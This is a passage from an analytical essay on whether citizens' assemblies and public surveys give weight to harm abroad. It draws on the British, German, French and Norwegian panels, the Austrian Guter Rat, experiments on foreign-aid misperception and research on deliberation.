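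Members may have learned plenty about harm abroad, since a British scientist can describe a flood in Bangladesh. But the Korean panellists' reaction to the camped-out residents suggests that hearing from a scientist is different from questioning someone whose house is at risk.

The German members began with a talk by Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and a video, which covered droughts, heatwaves and rising seas. The experts who later advised them on carbon pricing worked at German institutes. To remember those who were absent, the members also chose 20 things to keep in mind during the second session, and the organisers displayed these as silent participants in the online meetings. The list included world hunger, peace, the bee and the sea. Small groups sometimes referred to these items, and the assembly's principles included several of the terms.

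The French assembly shows how members from distant places might draw attention to harms there. Several members came from France's overseas departments and were determined to make their experiences heard. The assembly then reviewed its measures to make sure they wouldn't have perverse effects in those territories. People in equally distant foreign countries had no members to speak for them, and the report describes no similar review on their behalf. Residents of the overseas departments are French, though, so it's unclear how much of the attention they received was due to their representatives and how much to their nationality.

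### Fairness for whom?

At their first weekend, the British members agreed on 25 principles for the path to net zero, and each could then vote for eight as priorities. Climate Assembly UK reports that fairness within the UK came second, with 65 votes. Fairness for the most vulnerable people globally came joint nineteenth, with 24 votes, compared with an average of 34 per principle. The organisers displayed the top nine in the meeting rooms from then on, so global fairness appeared only on the printed list.

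The votes measured priority, not support, so they don't show that most members rejected global fairness. The global vote may also have split, since 32 people chose another principle about the UK's impact on the world and its role as a global leader. But even if nobody chose both, 56 people had one of the two among their eight, fewer than the 65 who chose fairness within the UK. Members were also about as concerned about climate change as the public. The organisers had selected them to match the population on this, and 49 per cent were very concerned, compared with 52 per cent of the public.

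In their opening statement, the members called for solutions that are fair to people with different jobs, incomes and housing, and to people in different parts of the UK. They mentioned future generations in the same statement, but not people in other countries.

The German members adopted ten guiding principles, including one that the climate transition must be socially just and another that it must be globally just. The second received 138 votes to 14, or 91 per cent. Its text points out that many other countries are harder hit than Germany, and calls on Germany to take responsibility for them and to put pressure on polluters. In the provisional results, Bürgerrat Klima's *Empfehlungen für die deutsche Klimapolitik* (2021), social justice had 97 per cent. (The final report gives 148 votes for social justice and 24 against. The 24 must be a misprint, since the assembly didn't have 172 members.)

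The difference between the German and British results may reflect how the assemblies voted rather than greater German concern for foreigners. The Germans could vote yes to every principle, and they adopted all ten. The British also agreed to all 25 of theirs, and fairness abroad fell behind only when they had to choose among them. Global justice might also have done badly in Germany if members had been limited to three votes each.

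### Did the target already cover the harm?

The British assembly's lack of attention to people abroad may mean that members discounted harm to them. Members may instead have assumed that the net zero target already dealt with that harm, which left them to argue about who in Britain should pay and what would have to change.

The approval rule helps to show why the second reading is plausible. Suppose two plans both meet the target and do the same harm abroad. A member should prefer the first plan if:

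**B₁ − H₁ − w × F > B₂ − H₂ − w × F**

The term w × F is the same on both sides and cancels, so a member who values foreigners as much as compatriots should make the same choice as one who ignores them. If the target did fix F, we could not infer w from the members' silence about foreigners. This would also explain part of the ranking of principles, because the choice of plan affects who pays in Britain much more than it affects Bangladesh.

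A target date doesn't fully determine the harm, because warming depends on total emissions along the way. If emissions fall in a straight line from 2020 to zero in 2050, the country emits 15 years' worth at the 2020 rate. If they stay level until 2040 and then fall in a straight line to zero in 2050, it emits 25 years' worth. British law limits such delay with five-year carbon budgets, but some of the assembly members' choices, such as how quickly to replace petrol cars, could still affect the total.

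Members could also question the 2050 target at the last weekend, when they were free to propose anything else they wanted to tell the government. They put forward 41 ideas, and Climate Assembly UK reports that 39 passed. The two that failed both called for an earlier date. One had 35 per cent in favour, 36 per cent against and 28 per cent unsure or who didn't mind. The other, under which a government that missed the earlier target might face a vote of no confidence, had 35 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against.

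An earlier date would impose costs in Britain and prevent harm that falls mostly on people elsewhere, so members with a low w would probably reject it, but so would members who doubted that the country could move faster. The members had spent six weekends on plans for 2050 and heard no new evidence before this vote. Fifty-nine per cent wanted another assembly on matters they hadn't discussed, possibly including whether 2050 was too late.

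Some routes to net zero also do more harm abroad than others. Britain can meet its target by closing a steelworks and importing the steel, because the target doesn't count the emissions from making that steel abroad.

### Imported emissions

Both the British and the French members noticed this gap. In the UK, 92 per cent wanted to reach net zero without pushing emissions elsewhere, and 85 per cent wanted to hold companies accountable for their emissions around the world. The members wrote these proposals themselves, so the remit didn't stop them from thinking about what happens abroad.

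The votes don't show that members cared about foreigners, though. Emissions that move from Wales to India still warm Wales, so a member with a w of zero who wanted to protect Britain's climate would also vote against moving them. A member might also just object to cheating on a target. And the proposals gave no figure for what British consumers would pay.

The French Convention put the average person's carbon footprint at 11.2 tonnes a year and attributed 47 per cent of the national footprint to imports, which would be about 5.3 tonnes per person. It asked the government to support a carbon tax at the European Union's borders, so that imported goods would carry a similar carbon price to European ones. The objective containing this proposal received 97.9 per cent of the valid votes.

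The members' main arguments were about France and Europe. They worried that their other proposals would make French and European firms less competitive, and they described the tax as a way to protect jobs and discourage companies from relocating. They also argued that emissions have to be considered globally, and hoped that European environmental standards would gradually spread to the rest of the world.

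The members' plan for the revenue is more revealing. The money would go only to greening French public services and companies that produce only in France. Part of the cost of such a tax could fall on exporters in poorer countries, yet none of the revenue would go to them. A member who gave foreigners equal weight might have wanted to return some of it, or at least to exempt the poorest countries. But greener French public services also reduce warming for everyone, and the members may not have thought about the exporters at all. Elsewhere in the report, they do seem to care about people abroad. They warned that many regions of the world could become uninhabitable, and asked French companies to help the places where their foreign subsidiaries operate, especially where climate change is having dramatic effects.

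### Paying for damage in other countries

Spending on damage abroad is a better test of w than cutting emissions, because most of its benefit goes to foreigners. The German members voted 109 to 40 to recommend spending part of the country's carbon price revenue on climate damage around the world.

Spending on damage abroad had less support than the principle of global justice, which received 138 votes, so some people who endorsed the principle didn't want to pay for it, at least not in this way. But a flat payment or "climate dividend" for people in Germany received 120 votes to 29, or 81 per cent, only eight points more than the spending abroad.

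The members then voted on how large the foreign share should be:

| Share of carbon revenue for damage worldwide | Votes |
|---|---|
| Calculated on the polluter-pays principle | 81 |
| One third | 9 |
| Neither of these | 62 |

Taken literally, the polluter-pays principle would make Germany cover the damage it causes. This is the position of Anthoff and Tol's "good neighbour", equivalent to a w of 1 for harm that Germany inflicts. But the ballot didn't include an estimate of the bill. The only option that gave a number got nine votes. Even if all 40 opponents of foreign spending chose "neither", so did at least 22 others, some of whom may have wanted a share smaller than a third.

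The members also recommended, by 143 votes to 8, reserving the carbon revenue for social compensation, research and infrastructure. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because a government could follow it fully and have no carbon revenue left for other countries. Damage abroad wasn't an option when the members voted on which of these uses should come first.

Still, the German result is evidence that citizens can bring up harm abroad themselves. In the carbon price sessions, members were asked how to ease financial burdens and use the revenue, with particular attention to social justice. The question didn't mention other countries. A team of members drew up the ballot from the discussions. This contrasts with the surveys in which hardly anyone named global inequality as a neglected issue. But the Germans had some prompting, since their overall remit included effects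 in other countries and an economist had spoken to them about different ideas of justice.

Self-interest could explain some of the support. The principle of global justice ends by linking climate policy to peace policy, and a member might want to prevent disasters abroad because they fear wars or refugees. The vote also did not commit anyone to a particular sum, whereas a Norwegian panel on the country's oil wealth was considering an actual fund.

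### The same questions in rich and poor countries

National assemblies answer different questions, so comparing them can't show how opinion differs between countries. To get around this, World Wide Views had groups of citizens in many countries discuss the same climate questions and vote on the same answers, in 2009 and again in 2015. The Danish Board of Technology's *Débat Citoyen Planétaire sur le Climat et l'Énergie*, the final report of the second round, says the UN climate secretariat took an active part in launching it. Argentina and Zambia were among the countries that took part.

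Answers about who should pay need to be interpreted differently in rich and poor countries. A Zambian who wants rich countries to pay more stands to gain, so that answer doesn't show how much weight Zambians give to foreigners. A Dane who says the same accepts a cost, so the answer is better evidence of the weight Danes give to foreigners. If Zambians favour larger payments than Danes do, both groups may be favouring their compatriots equally. If the two groups agree, the Danes may give foreigners a high weight, or they may believe that Denmark caused the damage and owes compensation.

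Another limitation of the design is that people talked only to others from their own country. A Dane voted without hearing a Zambian's argument and could learn what Zambians thought only from the results.

### Is the nation the wrong place to ask?

One criticism of national climate assemblies is that they turn a global problem into a set of domestic ones. Each country starts from its own target and asks its own residents how to meet it. The assembly never considers whether the target is fair to people elsewhere, and those with the strongest reason to object can't be members. On this view, better briefing papers wouldn't help much, because the neglect results from the question assemblies are asked and the rules on who can take part.

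The British assembly fits this criticism quite well. In France, someone from an exporting country might have asked where the border tax revenue would go. The book chapter *The Global Climate Assembly* discusses a transnational alternative, proposed by Dryzek and colleagues in 2011, that would bring together citizens chosen by lot from around the world. The chapter contrasts this with an elected global parliament, where competition between national interests would be hard to avoid.

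Defenders of national assemblies can reply that national governments set carbon prices and close coal plants, so advice to them is more likely to have an effect. A world assembly has no government to advise. Defenders can also point to Germany, where assembly members voted to help pay for damage abroad even though their official constituents included no foreigners.

The reply is more convincing about power than about fairness. The German members took up global justice under a remit that mentioned other countries, but a government commissioning an assembly can easily leave that mention out. The British members included global fairness in their list of principles on the first weekend. However, they didn't vote on whether to avoid pushing emissions to other countries until a general session on the last weekend, after they had settled nearly everything else.

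## How do citizens divide national wealth between home and abroad?

Norway puts the state's oil and gas profits into an investment fund, usually called the Oil Fund. According to Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?*, the fund was worth about $1.8 trillion in May 2025, or $326,000 per inhabitant. That spring, 56 Norwegians chosen by lot advised on how to use this wealth. They wanted to invest part of it in developing countries even if that earned less, but none of their proposals called for a bigger aid budget.

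Seven civil society organisations commissioned the panel, known as the Future Assembly. According to the assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), its task was to advise how Norway could use its wealth to benefit "the world, ourselves and future generations", and to say which of the world's problems Norway has particularly good reasons to help solve. Members met for 52.5 hours over eight sessions, two of them in-person weekends, and voted anonymously at the end. The nineteen proposals with more than 75 per cent support became recommendations, and the members also published six that had between 50 and 75 per cent.

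*Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations* (Pope, 2025) explains that the fund already invests abroad to shield Norway's economy from swings in oil income. These investments earn money for Norwegians, so they aren't gifts to foreigners. Norway gives something up for foreigners only if the fund accepts a lower return or more risk for their sake, or if the government spends some of the income on them. The government may spend up to 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, which usually covers about a fifth of its budget.

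### What the members asked for

Six of the 19 recommendations are mainly about investment or cooperation abroad.

| Recommendation | Stated cost to Norway | Stated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Set aside a percentage of the fund for developing countries | higher risk and lower return; no percentage given | social and economic development |
| 4. Reach the fund's 2% target for renewable energy quickly | none | green investment, especially in developing countries |
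| 9. Invest in education, health and infrastructure | time, resources and money, but with a financial return | less poverty, more stable societies, less dependence on aid |
| 10. Do more on global health and pandemics | more investment; no sum given | stronger health systems abroad, better protection in future crises |
| 11. Strengthen Norway's position in climate initiatives | more investment; no sum given | lower global emissions, fairer development |
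| 12. Build new strategic alliances | none | global solutions, partners who may become important |

More than three quarters of the voters backed each of these, and nobody filed a minority opinion against them. But most of them are weak evidence about w. A member with a w of zero could support pandemic prevention because diseases reach Norway, and the ninth recommendation because the money is supposed to earn a return. Only the second asks members to openly accept a loss to help people in poorer countries.

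None of the 25 published proposals included an explicit increase in the aid budget, though the government might pay for some of the health and climate work out of aid. The members hoped that investment in local businesses would eventually make poor countries less dependent on aid.

The members focused more on Norway when they considered the money that the government spends each year. They wanted parliament to earmark the fund's contribution to the budget for education, health, infrastructure, research and similar purposes, which they called crucial for the country's long-term development. They didn't list aid, but the government could still pay for it out of taxes, so the earmark wouldn't necessarily reduce it. The members also may not have meant to exclude foreigners, since they wrote elsewhere that the fund could strengthen education and health both in Norway and globally.

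A proposal for a "drastic" increase in spending on renewable energy and sustainable innovation got 70.2 per cent, three votes short of the threshold. (With 56 voters or fewer, only 33 votes out of 47 gives that figure, so nine members apparently didn't vote on it.) The version that passed left out "drastic" and added "in Norway", and either change could have won over three people. Adding "in Norway" may not have meant much, though, because the Norwegian text, reprinted in Framtiden i våre hender's *Lytt til folkepanelene, ta vare på mennesker og miljø* (2025), still gives solar projects in developing countries as an example of what to support.

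### Accepting a lower return

The cost of the second recommendation depends on what share of the fund is set aside, which the members left open. If parliament set aside 2 per cent, or $36 billion, and these investments earned two percentage points a year less than the rest, Norway would lose $720 million a year, or about $130 per inhabitant. That is a little over 1 per cent of the up to $54 billion a year that the government may spend from the fund. A member with quite a low w could accept this if the investments did a lot of good.

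The members were less willing to lower the fund's required return more generally. A proposal to do so for sustainable investments, with no upper limit and no restriction to developing countries, got between 50 and 75 per cent support. This is weak evidence that members would accept a loss for poor foreigners but not for the environment. The proposal also required Norway to avoid investing in the arms industry and fossil fuels, and some members may have opposed it for that reason alone, as the panel also recommended spending more on defence. The difference in support could also be tiny, since 74 per cent and 76 per cent fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

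The members weren't risking their own money. A lower return would shrink the fund gradually, so most of the cost would fall on future Norwegians. The seven organisations had no power to carry out the recommendations, so a member could vote for a costly one knowing that it might never be carried out. The Canadians who discussed scarce vaccines in 2021 had more at stake.

The members never had to say how much each group named in the remit should get, so their votes give no figure to compare with the shares people chose when Fabre asked them to divide the revenue of a wealth tax. An independent advisory board praised the members' work but pointed out that the real political decisions, in which not every concern can be met at once, still had to be made.

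The Norwegian government still aims for the fund to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an official committee proposed keeping most of the fund's climate requirements unchanged and letting economic considerations override ethical ones.

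### Duty, security and migration

The members' main moral argument was that wealth brings obligations. They wrote that Norway should use its money and influence to contribute to the world because this is "simply the decent thing to do". They reasoned more like Anthoff and Tol's altruist than like their good neighbour, who takes responsibility only for the damage he does. The members called it a moral paradox that the money for a greener future comes from oil and gas. But they concluded that Norway should use the money wisely, and didn't say that it owed anyone compensation.

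The members also gave reasons that would appeal to someone who cares only about Norwegians. They said development abroad would strengthen Norway's security, reduce migration pressure and give the country a clearer voice in international affairs. Sometimes they gave both kinds of reason in one passage. For example, they said that investing in social development abroad is important even when it brings Norway no immediate benefit, then added that less poverty and fewer conflicts make the world "safer for us all".

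It's hard to know which of these reasons persuaded members to vote for the recommendation. In the last session, they edited the text so that as many of them as possible could support it. A recommendation written this way tends to include more reasons, because a member who cares about poor children and another who worries about migration can both sign it. Members were also writing for politicians, and may have mentioned security because they thought it would persuade politicians. To find out which reasons mattered, researchers could have asked members to vote again on the second recommendation after telling a random half that the investments wouldn't affect migration or Norway's security. If support in that half had stayed as high, duty would have been enough to win their votes.

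Future generations may have mattered more to some members than foreigners did. Jonas Krogh, a 31-year-old member, told Pope that many had arrived with specific ideas for spending the money, such as new roads or free school lunches, and gradually dropped them. He said they all agreed that they wanted the money for future generations. He also said that the fund should help make the world a better place. These two wishes conflict if helping people abroad today leaves a smaller fund for Norwegians in 2080, and the recommendations don't specify which should take priority.

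### The organisations behind the question

The organisations that wrote the remit put "the world" first and assumed in one question that Norway should help solve some of the world's problems. They included Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid and Caritas, which all work in poor countries. If a finance ministry had written the remit, it might have asked how to keep the fund growing, and the citizens would probably have made fewer recommendations about developing countries.

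The organisations had no say over the recommendations, and a separate secretariat ran the meetings. Cathrine Skar, who worked for the secretariat, told Pope that many of the results didn't match the organisations' positions. The panel also asked for better roads, a stronger army and easier conditions for business. The sample doesn't seem to have leaned left either. The organisers balanced it by how people had voted in 2021, and it ended up with slightly too many Conservative voters and too few Socialist Left voters. They didn't balance it by views on aid, though, and only 9.5 per cent of the 40,000 people they invited signed up.

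The choice of speakers probably mattered too. The members heard from female farmers in Zambia, put forward by Norwegian Church Aid, one of the commissioners, and from the director of Norfund, a state-owned company that invests in businesses in developing countries. Three of the 19 recommendations cite Norfund as a model or propose giving it more money. Members may have judged that Norfund works well, but they might have recommended aid grants just as warmly if someone had argued for them in as much detail.

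Framtiden i våre hender, an environmental group and one of the seven commissioners, later chose to prioritise in its own work the recommendations on reducing consumption, appointing a commissioner for future generations and holding more citizens' assemblies. None of the three was about developing countries.

### Germany's role in the world

In January and February 2021, a German panel of citizens chosen by lot met online to discuss their country's role in the world. Their 32 proposals included more money for development cooperation, according to Mathis (2021) in *Mehr globales Gemeinwohl durch Bürger\*innenräte*. The Bundestag, which had agreed to try out the method, reported about 160 members, ten sessions and 50 hours of meetings, while Mathis puts the membership at 154.

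Slides from the citizens' assembly Bürgerrat Deutschlands Rolle in der Welt show that members also wanted development work to concentrate on the right to food, small farmers, and transport and storage to reduce food waste.

Norway already gave an unusually large share of its national income in aid, which may be why its panel didn't ask for more. Also, the German panel was set up to discuss foreign policy, so its members didn't have to weigh aid against spending on schools or roads at home. Their proposal shows that people will support more aid after long discussion, as the Americans did in 2003, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

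Migration came up in Germany too. According to the Bürgerrat Deutschlands Rolle in der Welt, members wanted a resettlement programme for asylum seekers, and wanted Germany to work within the EU to reduce the number of refugees by tackling the reasons people flee. They objected that deals with autocratic states that provoke or tolerate human rights abuses would run counter to this. Someone who only wanted fewer arrivals might have welcomed such deals, so the objection suggests some concern for the refugees themselves.

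### Giving away a fortune in Austria

The Norwegians and Germans gave advice, but a panel in Austria gave away money. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, let 50 people decide what to do with 25 million euros, most of her inheritance. The panel, called the Guter Rat ("good council"), announced 77 recipients in June 2024, according to AFP. Because the sum was fixed, every euro for work abroad would have left one less for work in Austria.

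The recipients worked on the environment, education, integration, health, poverty and other social issues. Paternoster's *Austrian heiress lets fifty citizens decide who will get her €25-million fortune* (2024) mentions a charity for homeless people and a nature conservation association. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) describes the beneficiaries as 80 projects from Austria, slightly more than AFP reported.

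The number of Austrian recipients isn't the share of the money that stayed in Austria, so it isn't enough to establish a strong preference for home. An Austrian charity can run a clinic in Ethiopia, and a group that campaigns in Vienna for fairer world trade is trying to help people elsewhere. A proper calculation would divide each grant according to where the recipient spends it. Even then, the result would reflect the members' preferences only if the rules let them choose foreign recipients as freely as Austrian ones.

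Members may also have thought that the money was owed to Austria. Fundraising-Magazin describes their work as *Rückverteilung*, roughly "giving back". If the state should have taxed Engelhorn's fortune, then spending it in Austria repays a debt to the society that went without the tax. A member could believe this and still have a w of 1. Norwegians can make a similar argument about the Oil Fund, since the Norwegian members called it the people's fund, meaning the Norwegian people.

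## What in deliberation widens concern, and what narrows it?

The Norwegian panel heard from Zambian farmers, talked in small groups and edited a joint text, and any of these could have made its members more or less willing to help people abroad. To find out which features matter, researchers have to vary them one at a time. They have done this most convincingly for information. People who learn how little their government spends on aid become much less keen to cut it, even if they never discuss it. The evidence on empathy and on giving reasons is weaker, because most of the experiments were about disagreements between compatriots. As for what narrows concern, moderated groups rarely drift towards extremes, but members may still favour their own country because they think that is their job.

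### Learning what aid costs

Goldberg and Woodworth (2026) report in *Budgetary Illusions* that Americans typically guess that foreign aid makes up 20 to 25 per cent of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1 per cent. In the 2003 poll in Philadelphia, knowledge of the aid budget and support for aid rose together, so it would help to know how that knowledge alone affects support.

In *We Spend How Much?*, Scotto, Reifler and colleagues tested this in February 2013 with 1,990 Americans and 1,010 Britons. Everyone said whether their government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on aid. The researchers randomly varied which figures the question mentioned.

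| Figure in the question | US: "too much" | US: "too little" | Britain: "too much" | Britain: "too little" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.6% | 7.8% | 62.5% | 8.1% |
| amount ($38 billion or £10.4 billion) | 63.0% | 4.1% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| share of the budget (1% or 0.7%) | 43.4% | 12.3% | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| both | 55.8% | 6.9% | 60.2% | 9.1% |

The percentage alone cut the "too much" answers by 20 points in the United States and 12 in Britain. Adding the amount undid most of that in both countries, presumably because any number of billions sounds like a lot. A conscientious briefing paper would give both figures, and might change fewer minds as a result. (The British percentage was also wrong. Aid took about 1.6 per cent of the budget, but 0.7 per cent was the figure in the news.)

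Surveys that ask the same people twice find larger effects. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,322 American adults about spending on foreign aid, told them it was about 1 per cent of the federal budget, and asked again. The share who said the country spent too much fell from 58 to 34 per cent, and the share who said it spent too little rose from 11 to 28 per cent. In PIPA's *Americans on Foreign Aid and World Hunger* (2001), a University of Maryland survey, 61 per cent first said "too much", but only 13 per cent did when asked to imagine learning that aid was 1 per cent of the budget. The share who said "too little" rose from 7 to 37 per cent.

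Information could explain anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the Philadelphia result. Support for more aid rose by 33 points there. The nearest equivalent in these surveys, the share saying "too little", rose by 4.5 points in the American half of the experiment by Scotto and colleagues, by 17 in the KFF poll and by 30 in the Maryland survey. The lowest figure comes from the best design, since each person saw only one version and nobody felt pressed to revise an answer they had just given. But the highest comes from November 2000, closest in time to Philadelphia, and Americans' responses have since become more divided by party. Among people who first said "too much" and then heard the true share, Goldberg and Woodworth found that about as many Republicans as Democrats stuck to their answer in 2000. By 2025, 62 per cent of Republicans did, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

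The correction may not last either. PIPA describes an earlier study in which people saw a breakdown of the budget that included aid. When researchers contacted them again several days later, most gave about the same inflated estimates as people who had never seen the breakdown. This could be a problem for a panel that meets monthly, though not for one that meets and votes in a single weekend.

Some of the error may come from how people define aid. According to Brookings, people who think of military spending as aid give estimates more than 50 per cent higher on average. The Maryland researchers tried to rule this out in 1996 by telling respondents not to count the cost of defending other countries, but the median guess was still 20 per cent.

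### Does the correction change w?

As in Philadelphia, people can change their answer without any change in w. Someone who wants aid to take 10 per cent of the budget should switch from "too much" to "too little" on learning aid's actual share. But in the experiment by Scotto and colleagues, most people who stopped answering "too much" moved only to "about right", so the 10 per cent that Americans typically propose probably isn't a firm preference.

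Opinions that the correction leaves unchanged are a better guide to w. In the 2001 report, 84 per cent agreed that taking care of problems at home is more important than giving aid. In *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025), a survey by the Maryland programme's successor, the Program for Public Consultation, nearly eight in ten found that argument convincing. Goldberg and Woodworth also estimate that about 36 per cent of people who already put aid at 1 per cent of the budget think this is too much. These people do not necessarily all have a low w, because some may expect the money to be lost to waste or corruption. In the 2025 survey, three in four found the argument about waste and corruption convincing.

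Other facts can increase giving in the same way. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, describes an experiment in which Americans learned how rich they were by world standards. They gave 16 per cent of a sum of money to an international charity, 56 per cent more than people who hadn't learned this gave. Those who already had an accurate idea of their position didn't change their views on aid. The larger donations needn't mean a higher w either, because people who learn how rich they are also learn how much poorer most foreigners are.

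Voice of the People's *Sustainable Development Goals* reports an October 2019 survey in which Americans were told what three programmes would cost and how many lives they would save, and asked whether the United States should pay its share if other rich countries paid theirs. The cost per death prevented is calculated here from the survey's figures.

| Programme | Worldwide cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Rise in US federal taxes | In favour |
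|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | $28 billion a year for ten years | 10 million in total | $28,000 | 0.5% | seven in ten |
| Ending chronic hunger | $93 billion a year | 9 million a year | $10,000 | 1.7% | two thirds |
| Clean water and sewers | $107 billion a year | 500,000 a year | $214,000 | 1.9% | six in ten |

Support varied more with the tax bill than with the number of lives saved. The hunger programme would prevent 18 times as many deaths a year as the water programme, for less money, and got only slightly more support. Clean water has benefits besides preventing deaths, which could explain some of this, but the small difference in support also resembles the numbing to large numbers in the Iran experiment. The answers are also weak evidence of how high w is, because someone who values saving an American life at $10 million should back even the water programme at a w of about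 0.02.

The 2019 respondents had also rated three arguments for more aid and three against. In March 2020 another sample got the same facts without the arguments and gave very similar answers, so the balanced arguments seem to have had little effect beyond that of the facts. One-sided arguments had a larger effect in another experiment, with about 1,300 Americans, reported by Good Authority. Of those who read that aid costs little, 28 per cent said the country spent too much on it, compared with 67 per cent of those who read no argument. An argument linking aid to corruption moved opinion the other way.

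### Imagining another person's position

*Seeing the Other Side?* (Muradova 2020) proposes that deliberation makes people think harder by getting them to imagine other people's lives. For this to work, participants need to meet people with different views and hear personal stories as well as facts. Muradova interviewed 11 of the 99 members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which advised on abortion, ageing, climate change and other topics between 2016 and 2018.

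One Irish member remembered the story of an older woman whose family or carers had put her in a home against her will, and said statistics could not convey what that was like. The same member thought stories mattered especially when the person concerned wasn't in the room. Another described elderly members who still opposed abortion but voted for change because it would affect younger people. A Korean panellist who wanted the reactors but voted against them for the sake of people in Fukuoka would be acting similarly. But the Irish members were thinking of other Irish people, some of whom sat at the same tables.

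The survey evidence from the assembly is thin. Among 69 members, those who said they usually try to see things from other people's point of view also tended to say they had weighed both sides more. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.61, depending on the question and on whether a few unusual answers were included. Both measures are self-reported, so anyone who likes to appear thoughtful would score high on each.

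Two experiments that Muradova summarises are closer to the question of how people treat outsiders. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä had Finns discuss immigration and found that they became more willing to consider the other side's perspective. The increase was larger among people with negative views of immigration who talked in mixed groups. Ugarriza and Nussio brought together former fighters and members of the community, which meant the fighters could ask for understanding in person. The researchers asked some groups to refer to their own lives when justifying their proposals. This improved the community members' attitudes to the former fighters, but not the fighters' attitudes to the community.

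Imagining another view can also leave opinions largely unchanged. In a later study, Muradova, in *Empathy and Political Reasoning*, had 74 international students in Belgium discuss assisted dying in small groups. Afterwards their written reasons were more complex, by 0.43 standard deviations, but their average support had moved only from 7.00 to 7.07 out of 10. The study had no control group, so some of the added complexity could have come from writing on the topic a second time. In Britain and Chile, people who only read about a couple who disagreed with them on universal basic income gave reasons no more complex than those of people who read about a couple who agreed. Pacific Standard's *Considering Your Opponent’s Perspective Isn’t Likely to Change Your View* describes research in which taking an opponent's perspective hardened people's original positions. Asking panellists to imagine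 a foreign government's view of their reactor might harden their positions too, while asking them to imagine an evacuated family might not.

### Giving reasons to fellow citizens

A speaker who wants to persuade a group has to appeal to something the others also care about, not just to her own interests. Theorists of deliberation hope that this makes people less selfish. Whether it also helps foreigners depends on who is listening, because in a room full of Koreans, everyone can accept "it's good for Korea" as a reason.

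Giving reasons seems to make speakers more persuasive. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups at a 2021 American event on political reform, climate and the economy. When members of a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers had justified what they said. New arguments had no such effect. People who hadn't spoken on the topic also moved, though slightly less. Justifications weren't randomly assigned to groups, so popular proposals may simply be easier to justify.

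If justified statements sway a group, it matters which justifications people find convincing. In the 2019 survey, seven in ten Americans, including about half of Democrats, were convinced by the argument that the country's first moral obligation is to its own citizens. About six in ten were convinced by the argument for a moral obligation to disadvantaged people around the world. The most convincing argument in the survey was about results, such as lives saved and children educated, and it convinced three in four people, including six in ten Republicans. So a panellist who wants to help foreigners may persuade more people by describing what help achieves than by arguing that foreigners matter equally.

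Having to give reasons can lead people towards national ones. Germans who wrote replies to comments about letting foreign residents vote, for example, then gave more arguments about shared values and language. To test whether the audience causes this, organisers could tell a random half of the groups that a panel in the affected country will read their reasons. If those groups gave more weight to harm abroad than the others did, that would suggest that justifying a decision to foreigners widens concern more than justifying it to compatriots.

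### When groups face other groups

In laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, two groups usually cooperate less with each other than two individuals do. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect and have several explanations for it. Groups expect other groups to be greedy, and their members support one another in taking more. Members may also feel they owe it to their side to win, so a person who would feel mean keeping money for herself can feel loyal keeping it for her group.

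The most worrying explanation for a national panel is that its members feel they owe something to their own side. A citizen whose country asks for her advice may see herself as something like its lawyer. She might divide her own money at a w of 0.6 and still vote as if w were 0.2, because she thinks she has no right to be generous with other people's safety. The Canadian who wanted to vaccinate everyone at home before giving doses away may have been reasoning like this, or may just have been afraid for relatives. Researchers could measure the effect by asking panellists just two questions about the same project, what would be right and what their government should do.

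However, the laboratory result doesn't transfer directly to deliberating panels. A Korean panel isn't competing against a Japanese one, and no rival group gains if the panel shows restraint. Members of a Deliberative Poll also answer alone and in private. The effect should be stronger when a panel advises on a real contest, such as a trade negotiation or the division of a scarce medicine.

Some researchers have suggested that thinking makes people less generous. In certain money games, people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time, although replications have had mixed results. The closest evidence on policy is that Americans who had to list pros and cons themselves supported the global climate scheme less. That could reflect a lower w, or they may just have noticed more practical problems.

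### Do discussion groups drift towards extremes?

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to push a like-minded group further in the direction it already leaned. If most panellists begin with a mild preference for compatriots, discussion could make that preference strong.

Group polarisation hardly appears in Deliberative Polls. Across 21 of them, mostly in the United States and Britain, 5,736 people discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups, giving 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in only 45.4 per cent of these pairings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.022 towards the middle. People did change their views, as the average opinion on an issue moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other.

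There is also little support for two related worries. Group members' views became more alike in 59.5 per cent of the combinations, but only slightly, with the standard deviation falling by an average of 0.013. Groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time.

These figures compare participants' views before and after deliberation, without subtracting any change among people who didn't deliberate. Part of the shift towards the middle could be statistical, because a group that happens to give unusually extreme answers once will tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions in their control groups converged when people answered the same questions again. Both points make it hard to attribute the slight moderation to deliberation, though neither supports the polarisation theory.

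The format of Deliberative Polls probably helps. Organisers assign people to groups at random, give them material from both sides, discourage shows of hands and don't ask for a joint decision. A citizens' assembly that edits and votes on a common text lacks some of these protections. In the wider literature, Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, of which roughly half found that discussion increased polarisation and half found that it reduced it.

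Random assignment also can't ensure that a group will consider harm abroad. A random group of South Koreans will disagree about nuclear power, but all of them will be South Korean. If nobody in the group thinks to count people in Japan, the moderator has no opposing view to draw out.

### How much does talking add?

Deliberation costs far more than sending people a briefing paper, and several experiments have tried to find out what the extra money buys. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, recruited 402 residents of two American states in 2017 to consider immigration reform. Two US senators had agreed to receive a report of the results. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

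- **Discussion:** groups of two to nine people typed messages to each other for 45 to 60 minutes, with a moderator, videos and a guide to the trade-offs.
- **Private thought:** people worked alone through the same videos and trade-offs, on screens that made it hard to rush.
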